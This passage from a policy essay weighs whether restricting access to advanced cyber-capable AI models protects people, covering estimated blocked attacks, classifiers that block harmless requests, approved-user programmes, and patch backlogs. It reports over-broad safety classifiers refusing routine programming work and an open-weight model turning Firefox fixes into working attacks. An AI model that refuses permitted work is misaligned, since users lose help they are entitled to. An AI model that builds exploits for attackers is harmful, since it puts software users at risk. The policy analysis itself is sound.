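The same formula applies to much rarer attacks. If there is one attempt at mass killing every two years, the lag is again six months, and 80 per cent of attackers have no alternative, the limit blocks 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 attempts per model, or one for every five models restricted in this way. If one attempt in ten would have succeeded and killed 10,000 people, the expected saving is 200 lives per model. No before-and-after study could detect this effect, but it would justify a good deal of inconvenience.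 However, the conclusion depends almost entirely on invented inputs, a usual problem with arguments about rare disasters.

In either case, a blocked attack may only be postponed, because a patient attacker can wait six months for the download. The limit then does lasting good only if the attack no longer works by the time the attacker tries it.

### Do the limits mainly burden defenders?

Critics say that attackers will get around the limits while defenders, who follow the rules, will lose access to the models. Their best example is Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. When it investigated a breach of its systems involving OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading American models blocked the work, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. A company in the middle of a break-in can spare much less time than a cold-medicine buyer who had to queue.

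Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that many users found the safeguards too broad. The classifier Anthropic added after the June order blocks even more harmless requests during routine programming.

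Approved-user programmes also leave most defenders out. Project Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, well under 1 per cent of the hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers that Anthropic estimated would probably need the most advanced tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) adds that AI companies now help decide which security firms get the best tools, and so which can compete. Anthropic's output-only products and larger verification programme should reduce this problem, because a small hospital can use a repaired program without applying for Mythos.

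Tom Uren went further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), arguing that open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos pointless. That claim was too strong in June 2026 and probably still was in October, when the best open-weight model remained well behind. But his argument gets stronger over time for any given model, and it already holds for the attacks that Kimi K3 can carry out.

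Supporters and critics of openness draw opposite lessons from the Hugging Face breach. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. Both could be right about different defenders, since a technology company can put a downloaded model to work the same day, while most hospitals have to wait for a supplier's update.

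The main defence of the limits is that they let defenders repair software before attackers get equally good tools. The first weeks of Project Glasswing support this only in part, because defenders found flaws much faster than they repaired them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's count for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 repairs.

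If those repairs took the six or seven weeks since the programme began, fixing the rest at the same pace would take maintainers about two years, far longer than any measured lag. This estimate is too pessimistic, because many of the reports must have been only days or weeks old. But Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

Publishing a fix can help attackers for a while, because it shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned the fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders therefore need to write and deliver the repair within the lag. For a browser that updates itself, this might mean shortening a gap of days or weeks. But a hospital scanner or a water company's control system may go years without an update, so a six-month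 lead helps very little unless someone uses it to disconnect or replace the machine.
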